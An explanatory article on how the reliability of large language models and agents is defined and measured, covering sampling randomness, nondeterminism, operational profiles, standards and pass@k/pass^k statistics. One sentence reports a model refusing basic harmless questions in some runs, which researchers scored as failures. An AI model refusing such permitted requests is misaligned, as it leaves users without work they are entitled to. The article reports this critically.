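# Defining and Measuring the Reliability of Large Language Models

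## Randomness and failure in language models

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train it on a very large amount of writing, and people use it to answer questions, write software or, with the right tools, carry out work over many steps. In engineering, reliability is a product's ability to do its required job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition is harder to apply to a language model than to a pump or a payroll program, because the same model can answer the same request correctly one time and incorrectly another.

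Suppose a person who lives 100 metres from a car wash wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put this question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20 trials with the same surrounding instructions. Six responses recommended driving, but only two of those mentioned that the car must be at the car wash. Five other responses mentioned this but did not recommend driving.

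An average score does not show this kind of behaviour. Suppose two models each score 70% on a test of 100 questions. The first answers 70 questions correctly every time and the other 30 wrongly every time. The second answers each question correctly in seven attempts out of ten. A user of the first model can learn which questions not to give it, while a user of the second has to check every answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of average scores for agents, which are language models connected to tools and software that let them act over several steps.

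Real systems mix the two patterns. *Bank-World* (2026) gave 25 banking tasks to four models in two settings, with eight attempts each. Of the 200 combinations of model, setting and task, 23 succeeded on all eight attempts, 51 failed on all eight, and 126 had both successes and failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found a similar mix on easy questions, testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The five best models were right in 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to about 86% when a model had to answer each of four versions of a question correctly four times in a row. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six recorded attempts, and half from questions it missed only sometimes. The researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, so these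 rates do not carry over to everyday requests.

In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study led by Saffron Huang and published by Anthropic in March 2026, found worries about unreliability (invented facts, false citations, the labour of checking) in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. One interview could count towards several concerns, so the 26.7% is not the share of people who fear unreliability most. Worry about jobs was also the better predictor of a person's overall view of AI. The sample consisted of people who already used Claude, and when Anthropic surveyed Americans at large, job loss came first, at 64%. Of the Claude users who described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, 79% had experienced it themselves.

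### How a run comes about

A run is one attempt by a model or agent at one task. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the request and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, write this in two stages:

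$$T = P_{\mathcal V}(x,\theta), \qquad y = f_{\text{decoding}}(T)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ is the set of parameters (the numbers fixed by training), $T$ is the sequence of probability distributions over tokens, and $y$ is the finished output. The output can vary even when the parameters stay the same, because the second stage usually involves a random draw.

A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $\tau$, its probability is

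$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

In an invented example, a model chooses between two tokens, "walk" with a score of 2 and "drive", the correct answer, with a score of 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Raising the temperature to 2 changes them to 62% and 38%, and lowering it to 0.5 changes them to 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "walk" approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" has come to mean that the software always takes the most probable token. Lowering the temperature in this example makes the model more consistent but also more often wrong.

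Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes all the later ones, so a small early difference can change everything after it. An agent also acts on what it writes, so a different word can lead to a different command, which returns a different result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) asked Qwen3-32B twice to add the same small feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The two runs produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file and put the new code in a place where it broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and completed the task.

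Such splits tend to come early. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model trained further on programming, typically diverged at the fifth token when the temperature was 1.

### Variation at temperature zero

Both Django runs used temperature zero, which in theory makes the output deterministic. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced the remaining variation to the combined effect of rounding, the grouping of requests, and the load on the server.

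Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of these rounded additions for every token.

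Rounding would give the same result every time if the numbers were always added in the same order, but the order can change with the number of requests a server is handling. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level routines split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. A user who sends the same prompt at a quiet moment and at a busy one may therefore get slightly different scores, and when two tokens are almost tied, a slight difference can change which one ranks higher. An older explanation was that the many parallel processors on a graphics chip (GPU) might finish in an unpredictable order, but He showed that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same bits each time.

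Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the model used routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers then built the method into SGLang, a program for serving models.

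The fix works only for a single, unchanged installation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs also alter a model's responses. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, giving an early rounding difference more steps in which to grow. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models do not offer a temperature setting, so many users cannot set it at all.

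Lowering the temperature does not always help. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two DeepSWE-preview runs typically diverged at the 56th token at temperature zero, rather than the 5th, but the scores of whole test runs varied as much as before. With one of the two sets of agent software, the share of tasks the model solved fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Identical output makes errors easier to trace, but the repeated answer can still be wrong.

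### Tasks, failures and success probability

A task is one bounded piece of requested work, from the request to the final result. Someone has to decide where the task begins and ends. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a customer-service model's task might be a single reply or a whole billing dispute that takes several exchanges. A failure is a run in which the system does not deliver the required service under the stated conditions. The grader is the procedure that decides whether a run failed. It was a list of text patterns in the car-wash study, a set of automated tests in the Django case, and another language model in *Humanity's First Exam*. A grader can be mistaken, so the failures it records may differ from the actual failures.

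The success probability, $p$, is the chance that a given system succeeds on a given task in one run. In principle it is the total probability of all the outputs that would pass. Nobody can compute that sum, because it would mean grading every answer the model could possibly give. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) therefore uses the usual substitute, which is to draw $K$ independent answers, grade each one as $r^{(k)} = 1$ for correct or 0 for wrong, and take the average:

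$$\hat p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r^{(k)}$$

The estimate is right on average but crude when there are few runs. Five runs can yield only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The six correct car-wash answers out of 20 give an estimate of 30%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%.

The figure that developers most often publish is pass@1, the average chance of success in a single run. For a test with $N$ tasks it is the mean of their success probabilities:

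$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run each task once and report the fraction solved. To measure how much scores vary between runs, they ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an announced improvement of two or three points can be luck. Running each task once also cannot distinguish the two imaginary models that both score 70%, however many tasks are used. Testers have to repeat the same task to tell them apart, as they do to calculate the related measures pass@k (at least one of $k$ runs succeeds) and pass^k (all $k$ succeed).

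### Three sources of uncertainty

An assessor who wants to know whether a system will fail next week faces three sources of uncertainty. The first is random variation between runs. Even if a model were known to have exactly a 30% chance of answering the car-wash question correctly, its next answer could be right or wrong. The second is the mix of future tasks, which engineers describe with an operational profile, the probability distribution of tasks and conditions in use. The third is that the assessor does not know which inputs cause failure, since any test covers a tiny part of what people might type.

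Different evidence is relevant to each kind of uncertainty. Repeating a task gives a better estimate of its success probability, but the outcome of the next run remains just as uncertain. Records of use help estimate the mix of tasks. Uncertainty about untested inputs shrinks only when someone tests more of them, and a thousand runs of the car-wash question don't show how well the model handles a tax return. Statisticians call this last kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would reduce it. Ou and colleagues use the term for gaps in what a model has learned, such as events after its training ended, rather than gaps in what an assessor knows about the model.

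Conventional software already has the second and third problems. A program does not wear out, and a fault produces the same failure whenever the same input and internal state recur. Zhao explains that its failures look random to an assessor only because nobody knows all the inputs that trigger a fault, or when users will supply them. For a fixed input and state, such a program succeeds with probability 0 or 1, but a language model's probability of success can be anything in between, so one success does not show that the model will always handle that input correctly.

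Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model server at temperature zero returns exactly the same results when given exactly the same set of requests. In that sense, the server is also a deterministic program, but its response to one user can depend on what other users send at the same time, which that user cannot control.

A difference that is harder to remove is that a learned system has no full specification. A programmer can decide that a calculator should ignore spaces between digits and signs, and write the program accordingly. Nobody has written down the correct output for every request a language model might receive, and its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer can read and check. If one wording of a request works, a tester therefore has no rule for concluding that another wording will.

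### What belongs to the system

A success probability describes a whole system, and the model's parameters are one part of it. Zhao counts the system prompt, decoding settings, document retrieval, content filters and request routing as parts of the system being assessed. For agents, the tools are also part of it. Changing any of these can change the result even when the model stays the same.

Changing only the instructions can take a model from failing every time to succeeding every time. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six sets of instructions, with 20 runs each. With no instructions, the model never gave the right answer. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right in 85% of runs. When the instructions also defined a role and gave details about the user and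 the car, it was right in every run. In the follow-up study with Sonnet 4.6, the situation-task-action-result instructions alone produced the right answer in all 100 runs. Placed inside the longer instructions of a working product, they produced it in 30% of runs with one version and 0% with another. These percentages come from one trick question and don't generalize, but a developer who had tested the short instructions and shipped the long ones would have greatly overestimated how often the model answered it correctly.

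Larger tests show similar effects. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks with two sets of agent software, and it solved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 79.3% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly at its lowest tested reasoning effort and 91.7% at its highest. The language of a request also matters. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) defines a separate success probability for each translation of a mathematics problem.

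Filters also affect reliability. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 returned a refusal in 1.6% of runs. The researchers scored these as failures because they thought a model should not refuse such basic, harmless questions. The model behind a product name can also change. After the researchers wrote their questions but before they ran the final tests, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

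## Reliability as the probability of working without failure

After deciding what belongs to the system, an assessor must state what it has to do, for how long and under what conditions. The engineering definition from the introduction includes all three. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) online vocabulary, defines reliability as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". Engineers measure the interval in units that suit the item, such as hours, operating cycles or distance. The conditions include how people operate the item, the stress on it, its surroundings and its maintenance.

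Electropedia has a separate entry for reliability in a narrower sense, the probability that the item performs as required throughout the interval. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, part of a reference work on systems engineering, points out that calculating this probability requires an explicit definition of the item's function. The interval can be measured in units other than time. A nuclear protection system acts only when something goes wrong in the reactor, so engineers rate it by the probability that it fails when it has to act. A language model also does nothing between requests, so its interval is most naturally a number of tasks.

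### Safety, security and availability

Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and safety concerns the harm that results. A system can have either property without the other, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. A medical chatbot that fails in one conversation out of 10,000 is reliable by most standards, but unsafe if that failure is advice to take a fatal dose. A chatbot that passes most questions to a nurse may harm nobody and still fail at its job most of the time.

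A tester can estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a fault, but an attacker who finds one will use it again on purpose. Zhao therefore leaves security, which concerns deliberate attacks, to a separate analysis.

Availability is the share of time a system is ready for use. A service that drops out for one second in every hour is available 99.97% of the time but cannot finish a two-hour job without interruption. Electropedia treats availability as a result of reliability, maintainability and supportability, and groups them all under "dependability". Rabanser and colleagues leave availability out of their measures for agents because it depends on the servers rather than on the agent's behaviour. But a customer who gets an error message has not received the service, so anyone who publishes a reliability figure should state whether outages count as failures.

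### Definitions in AI standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have not settled on one meaning of reliability for AI. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a new technical specification, collects the definitions in their existing documents. TS 5723 (2022) keeps the engineering definition and changes only "interval" to "time interval". The AI terminology standard from the same year, 22989, instead defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The same phrase appears in Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry about the Internet of Things. This definition doesn't mention an interval, conditions or probability, so it does not settle whether a model that produces the intended result seven times out of ten is reliable.

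ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard on the quality of AI systems, groups several properties under reliability: availability, robustness, fault tolerance, recoverability and "maturity", which engineers measure with quantities such as the failure rate. A second edition, *Quality models for AI systems*, is in draft. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, lists "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, according to the ISO/IEC proposal.

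The proposed specification would turn the engineering definition into a procedure in which assessors use failure records to estimate how likely an AI system is to run without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. According to the proposal, this assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. That is hard to reconcile with 22989, which describes a reliable system as one that gives the required predictions and decisions "consistently correctly", or with 25059, which makes robustness part of reliability.

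The exclusion of correctness is also hard to apply. An earlier outline from the ISO/IEC committee describes an agent that books meetings and sometimes proposes overlapping ones. The committee calls this a reliability failure, although the error is in the content of the output. A language model's service consists of its output, so counting its failures requires judging whether the output is right. The specification was still a working draft in May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* project record.

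### The operational profile

How often a system fails depends on its operational profile, the mix of tasks that people give it. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the next task is $x$, and $p(x)$ the system's success probability on that task. The chance that the next task is $x$ and that the system fails it is $\pi(x)\,(1-p(x))$. Only one task can come next, so the failure probability per task, $q$, is the sum of these chances:

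$$q=\sum_{x}\pi(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)$$

For a conventional program, which either always or never fails on a given input, $q$ is the share of uses whose input triggers a fault. Zhao gives the formula in this form for safety systems. A model's pass@1 score is $1-q$ for a profile in which users ask only the test questions, each equally often.

Suppose a support bot fails in 1% of conversations about account balances and 15% of conversations about disputed charges. At a company where disputes make up a tenth of the conversations, the bot's failure probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.4%. At a company where disputes make up half, the same bot fails in 8% of conversations. Zhao calls reliability "user-specific" for this reason, and adds that users may also differ in what they count as a failure.

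### Faults, failures and two kinds of test

A program with hundreds of known faults can be more reliable than a program with three, because some faults cause failures far less often than others. Zhao illustrates this with E. N. Adams's classic 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in the study each caused a failure, on average, roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

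A collection of trick questions that a model gets wrong is a list of faults in this sense. The car-wash question exposed a real weakness, but few people ever need to ask it. A failure that is rare for each user can still be frequent for the provider. If a service has a billion users and each would encounter a certain failure once in 5,000 years, it happens about 550 times a day.

Software engineers test for two purposes. In debug testing, they look for failures to find and remove the faults that cause them, so they choose hard, varied or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether it fails rarely enough. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds difficult, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

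Most of the best-known benchmarks for language models are closer to debug testing, because their designers select difficult questions that separate one model from another. The set of easy questions that Kelly and colleagues used, for example, contains only questions that some model had already failed. Other benchmarks are designed to cover a representative range of tasks, but including a type of task does not guarantee that it has the same weight in the benchmark as in a given person's use.

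Testers can convert one kind of evidence into the other if they know how their selection differs from the profile. Suppose they test the support bot on 100 balance conversations and 100 disputes, and it fails in one of the first group and 15 of the second. The raw failure rate is 16 out of 200, or 8%. At the company where disputes are a tenth of the work, balance conversations are 1.8 times as common as in the test (90% against 50%) and disputes 0.2 times as common. The corrected estimate is

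$$\hat q=\frac{1\times 1.8+15\times 0.2}{200}=2.4\%$$

This technique, importance sampling, lets testers concentrate on the cases most likely to fail without exaggerating the failure rate. It cannot estimate reliability on kinds of tasks they never tested. If the test contained no conversations in Spanish, for example, testers cannot learn how the bot performs in Spanish by changing the weights.

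### Success over several tasks

The failure probability covers only the next task, and people usually depend on a system for longer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define the reliability of a language model as the probability that it completes $n$ future tasks without a failure, where each task is an independent draw from the operational profile. Their method for estimating it is called HIP-LLM, short for "hierarchical imprecise probability". Each draw succeeds with probability $1-q$, and because the draws are independent the probabilities multiply:

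$$R(n,\pi)=\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ tasks succeed})=(1-q)^n$$

The researchers tested four models, all now well behind the best, on two sets of reading questions. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H contains multiple-choice questions from high-school reading tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. If nine tasks in ten resemble BoolQ and the other resembles RACE-H, GPT-4o's chance of success on the next task is 0.9 × 90.9% + 0.1 × 55.2% = 87.3%. The table gives the results for both models under two mixes of tasks.

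| Model | Share of BoolQ / RACE-H tasks | Next task succeeds | Next ten all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% / 10% | 87.3% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 10% / 90% | 58.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% / 10% | 89.4% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% / 90% | 84.6% | 19% |

The mix hardly changes Sonnet 4.5's chance of completing a single task without failure, because its two scores are close. Over ten tasks, however, that small difference reduces its chance of completing them all from a third to less than a fifth.

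The figures are better as an illustration than as facts about GPT-4o. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assumed the mixes rather than measuring them. The 55.2% is also doubtful, because GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version, scored 82.0% on the same questions, and the paper's description of its RACE-H plots places GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o-mini. The printed scores, combined using the paper's own weights for all four test sets, would give GPT-4o about a 68% chance of success on the next task, but the researchers report 80% to 87% for every model.

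The table also treats the success rates as known, when an assessor has only test results. Suppose a model passes 19 of 20 test tasks, and the assessor began by treating every success rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule, which updates such a starting assumption in the light of evidence, then gives an average $\theta$ of 20/22, or 91%. Raising 91% to the tenth power gives a 39% chance of ten successes in a row. That is too low, because the assessor should average $\theta^{10}$ over all the values that $\theta$ might have:

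$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^{10}]=\frac{B(30,2)}{B(20,2)}=\frac{20\times 21}{30\times 31}\approx 45\%$$

Here $B$ is the beta function, a standard integral. The answer is higher because the true rate may be close to 100%, and a model that good would almost always complete all ten tasks.

The starting assumption affects the result when there are few tests, and assessors can reasonably disagree about it. HIP-LLM therefore accepts a range of assumptions and returns a range of forecasts. For example, an assessor might believe that a model succeeds in 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 earlier observations would justify. The method also treats results on one type of task as some evidence about related types, such as different kinds of programming problem.

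Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested how much an accurate profile helps by simulating a system whose true success rate was 58.6%. They used a simple statistical model, and its estimate was off by 1.3 percentage points when it took the task frequencies from the sizes of the test sets, and by 0.8 points with the true frequencies. With ten times as many tests, the error was 0.5 points using the test-set sizes and 0.7 points using the true frequencies. The simulation therefore does not show that a better profile always gives a better estimate, and differences this small may be due to chance.

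The formula requires each task to start in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools. Drawing each question independently also hides a difference that matters to some users. The two imaginary models from the introduction each score 70%, so they have the same reliability under this definition, with about a 3% chance of ten successes in a row. But if a user picks one question at random and asks it ten times, the model that always answers the same 70 questions correctly has a 70% chance of getting all ten attempts right, while the model that is right seven times out of ten on every question still has only about a 3% chance.

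### Whether the definition suits language models

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition can yet apply to agents. The definition requires a clear notion of failure, an operational profile and a limited set of operating conditions, all of which they consider currently ill-defined for agents. They therefore measure aspects of behaviour directly while the theory develops. Zhao holds that the concept of reliability stays the same for language models and only the modelling becomes harder, as long as the assessor specifies the users and the conditions of use. Zhao's paper concerns language-model services and is not a direct reply to Rabanser and colleagues. It leaves a full framework for agents to later research.

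Two very different systems help to test these positions. One is an open-ended assistant that browses the web and uses software tools for anyone who signs up. The other is Zhao's example, a bot that answers customers' questions about their bills. The bot can read a limited account summary and the company's policy documents, and can recommend handing the customer over to a person, but it cannot change the account.

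**Failure.** Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent may reach the right result by unsafe steps, or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule. According to Zhao, assessors must write down in advance what counts as a failure, including how to treat a refusal, a handover or an abandoned conversation. A company can do this for the billing bot, but for the assistant it can do so only for one kind of failure at a time. For example, it might count invented citations across all conversations, but this would measure only the reliability of the assistant's citations.

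A language model's reliability can be measured once its job is stated precisely, and it can differ between jobs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, worked on block-stacking puzzles. GPT-4 produced a valid plan on the first attempt for 40 of 100 puzzles. As a judge of plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. When a separate checking program returned invalid plans to GPT-4 for revision, 88 of the 100 final plans were valid.

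The same model's measured reliability can also change with the definition of failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on 257 Python problems and found a success rate of 47.1% when only the first solution counted and 49.4% when one correct solution out of three was enough.

**Operational profile.** Estimating a failure rate does not require a list of every possible task. This weakens the objection from Rabanser and colleagues, who conclude that an agent has no fixed distribution of tasks because it may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. A company can estimate last month's failure rate by grading a random sample of that month's conversations, whatever they were about. Providers of general assistants hold such records, and OpenAI has published a report on how people use ChatGPT.

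Last month's failure rate is hard to apply to next month's use. People find new uses for an assistant, and an average over all uses may not describe any one of them well. An agent's actions also affect the conditions it works in. If it searches for the wrong term, it gets different web pages from those the right term would have returned, so a new version of the agent changes the conditions as well as the behaviour.

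For the billing bot, company records show which problems come up, how often and in what languages, but privacy rules limit what the company can use, and the customers who leave feedback may not be typical. Where the exact frequencies are unknown, Zhao proposes using a range of plausible profiles and checking them against later results. Neither Zhao's paper nor HIP-LLM tests this proposal. HIP-LLM instead uses the sizes of public test sets as a stand-in for real use, and warns against doing so in an actual deployment.

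**Operating conditions.** Rabanser and colleagues give two reasons why an agent's operating conditions are unclear: the agent behaves randomly, and the software, data and users around it keep changing. Randomness alone is not an obstacle, because engineers developed reliability theory largely for parts that fail at random. Change is a more serious problem. Zhao would tie each reliability claim to one version of the service and give the claim an expiry date. A company can do this for the billing bot if it controls which model the bot uses, but not for the open-ended assistant, because it cannot stop the web from changing.

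Many companies rent a model that its supplier updates without warning. The ISO/IEC outline describes a product built on such a model, where updates sometimes change the format of the model's output and the rest of the product stops working. The committee suggests recording how often such updates occur and treating them statistically, like other failures of complex systems. The failure rate then includes these unpredictable changes, but estimating it well takes many updates.

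The classical definition of reliability works for a billing bot because the company can define what counts as a failure, sample how customers use the bot, and control which version is running. For an open-ended assistant, the definition supports narrow claims about particular failures and groups of users. A single reliability figure for the whole assistant would depend mostly on the assumed mix of uses.

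The two papers are closer than this contrast suggests. Rabanser and colleagues head their discussion "Measurement before formalization", but they write that measurement and formalization "must proceed in parallel", and they present their measures as a first step towards the classical approach. A company can use those measures to compare how steadily two agents behave on the same tasks, but it also needs an operational profile to estimate how often its customers will meet a failure.

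### A complete reliability claim

Zhao gives an example of a full claim for the billing bot. The company accepts a given version of the service only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5% per conversation for customers whose use matches a stated operational profile. The threshold is hypothetical, and Zhao does not recommend it as a standard.

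The unit is one conversation about one billing dispute. It begins with a new request and ends with an answer, a handover to a person, an abandoned chat or a preset limit on length. A serious failure is one rated level 3 or higher on a severity scale, such as materially wrong advice, the disclosure of private account information or a false report that the dispute is resolved. An awkward sentence would not count. Experts check a sample of the grader's decisions, and the assessor accounts for the grader's error rate in the final bound.

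The upper bound helps protect the company from accepting a bot that fails too often but happened to do well in testing. Over many repetitions, the method used to calculate the bound gives a figure at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. In Zhao's illustration, the tests yield an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. Because the bound is above the 2.5% limit, the company should not accept the bot on this evidence, even though the estimate is below the limit. The true rate may still be below 2.5%, and further tests could show that. If the company tests too few conversations, the bound will be above the limit even if the bot never fails.

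Testing more conversations tightens the bound only as far as they add new information. If hundreds of test conversations concern the same billing error, the bot may get them all right or all wrong for the same reason, and a calculation that treats them as independent will give too low a bound. A larger sample also does not correct a profile that does not match the customers or a grader with a consistent bias.

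An average failure rate for all customers can also hide a much higher rate for some of them. An average of 1.8% could mean a rate of 20% for the one customer in twenty who writes in a less common language and a little over 0.8% for everyone else. A company that wants to make a promise to the smaller group has to state and test a separate claim. Customers also word the same request in different ways, so Zhao would have the assessor estimate how common each wording is.

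Changes in the service, its use or the grading can make the claim invalid. A new model, or a change to any other part of the system, creates a different service, so the old results describe one that is no longer running. A price rise that leads to many disputes changes the operational profile. The assessor may be able to reweight the old results, provided the tests covered every kind of conversation in the new profile. A new severity scale or grader model can change the measured failure rate even if the bot behaves the same.

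Zhao would record the version of the service, the profile and the grading procedure together, with a review date. The company would monitor the service lightly between reviews and run the full set of tests again after any material change, so it would not have to repeat an expensive assessment for every small release.

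## Consistency across repeated runs

Consistency is how similar a system's results are when it repeats a task under the same conditions. A failure rate for the next task does not show whether a system that handled a request today will handle it again tomorrow. Testers measure consistency by running each task several times and counting the successes.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

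Suppose a system succeeds on a task with probability $p$ and its runs are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is pass^k:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

For a benchmark with many tasks, testers calculate the measure for each task and then average the results.

Pass@k became widely known through programming tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each problem and only one had to pass the automated tests. The second figure is useful to a programmer who has such tests and can discard the failed attempts, but much of the benefit disappears without the tests. A further-trained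 version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose the best of 100. It solved 44.5% when they instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token.

Settings that raise pass@k can also make a model less consistent. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of the smaller models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one.

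A customer-service agent usually has one chance with each customer. For such work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. The agent talks to a customer simulated by GPT-4 and has to follow a company's rules while it changes orders or flight bookings in a database. A program then compares the database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models tested, succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

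If GPT-4o had a 61.2% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. The actual figure was about ten times higher because GPT-4o succeeded almost every time on some tasks. The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording changed between runs. Pass^8 in τ-bench therefore reflects both how well the agent handles different conversations about the same request and its own randomness.

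Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so testers estimate both measures from $n$ runs of a task, of which $c$ succeeded:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. Suppose a model succeeds in five of six runs. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Every choice includes at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 choices leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

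Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives 48%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why this method overestimates the true value on average. For example, the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin is 25%. The formula above gives 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise, which averages 25% over many repetitions. Squaring the observed share of heads gives 0% after no heads, 25% after one and 100% after two, which averages 37.5%.

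An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a single case, especially when $k$ is close to $n$. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents in simulated conversations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs and so has an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%. If the agent's true success probability is 80%, its true pass^8 is 17%. The estimate would have been 20% with nine successes, 100% with ten, and zero with seven or fewer.

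### Two agents with the same average

*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which is correct only if all eight bring the same task. Suppose two agents are like the imaginary models in the introduction, but with an average success rate of 80%. Agent A always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task.

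| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in four runs of the same task (pass@4) | 80% | 99.8% |
| Four successes in four runs of the same task (pass^4) | 80% | 41% |
| Success on four fresh tasks, drawn at random from a large pool | 41% | 41% |

Agent A gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so its first three figures are the same. The agents perform equally well across four new tasks because each has an 80% chance of success on any new task, and therefore a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding on all four.

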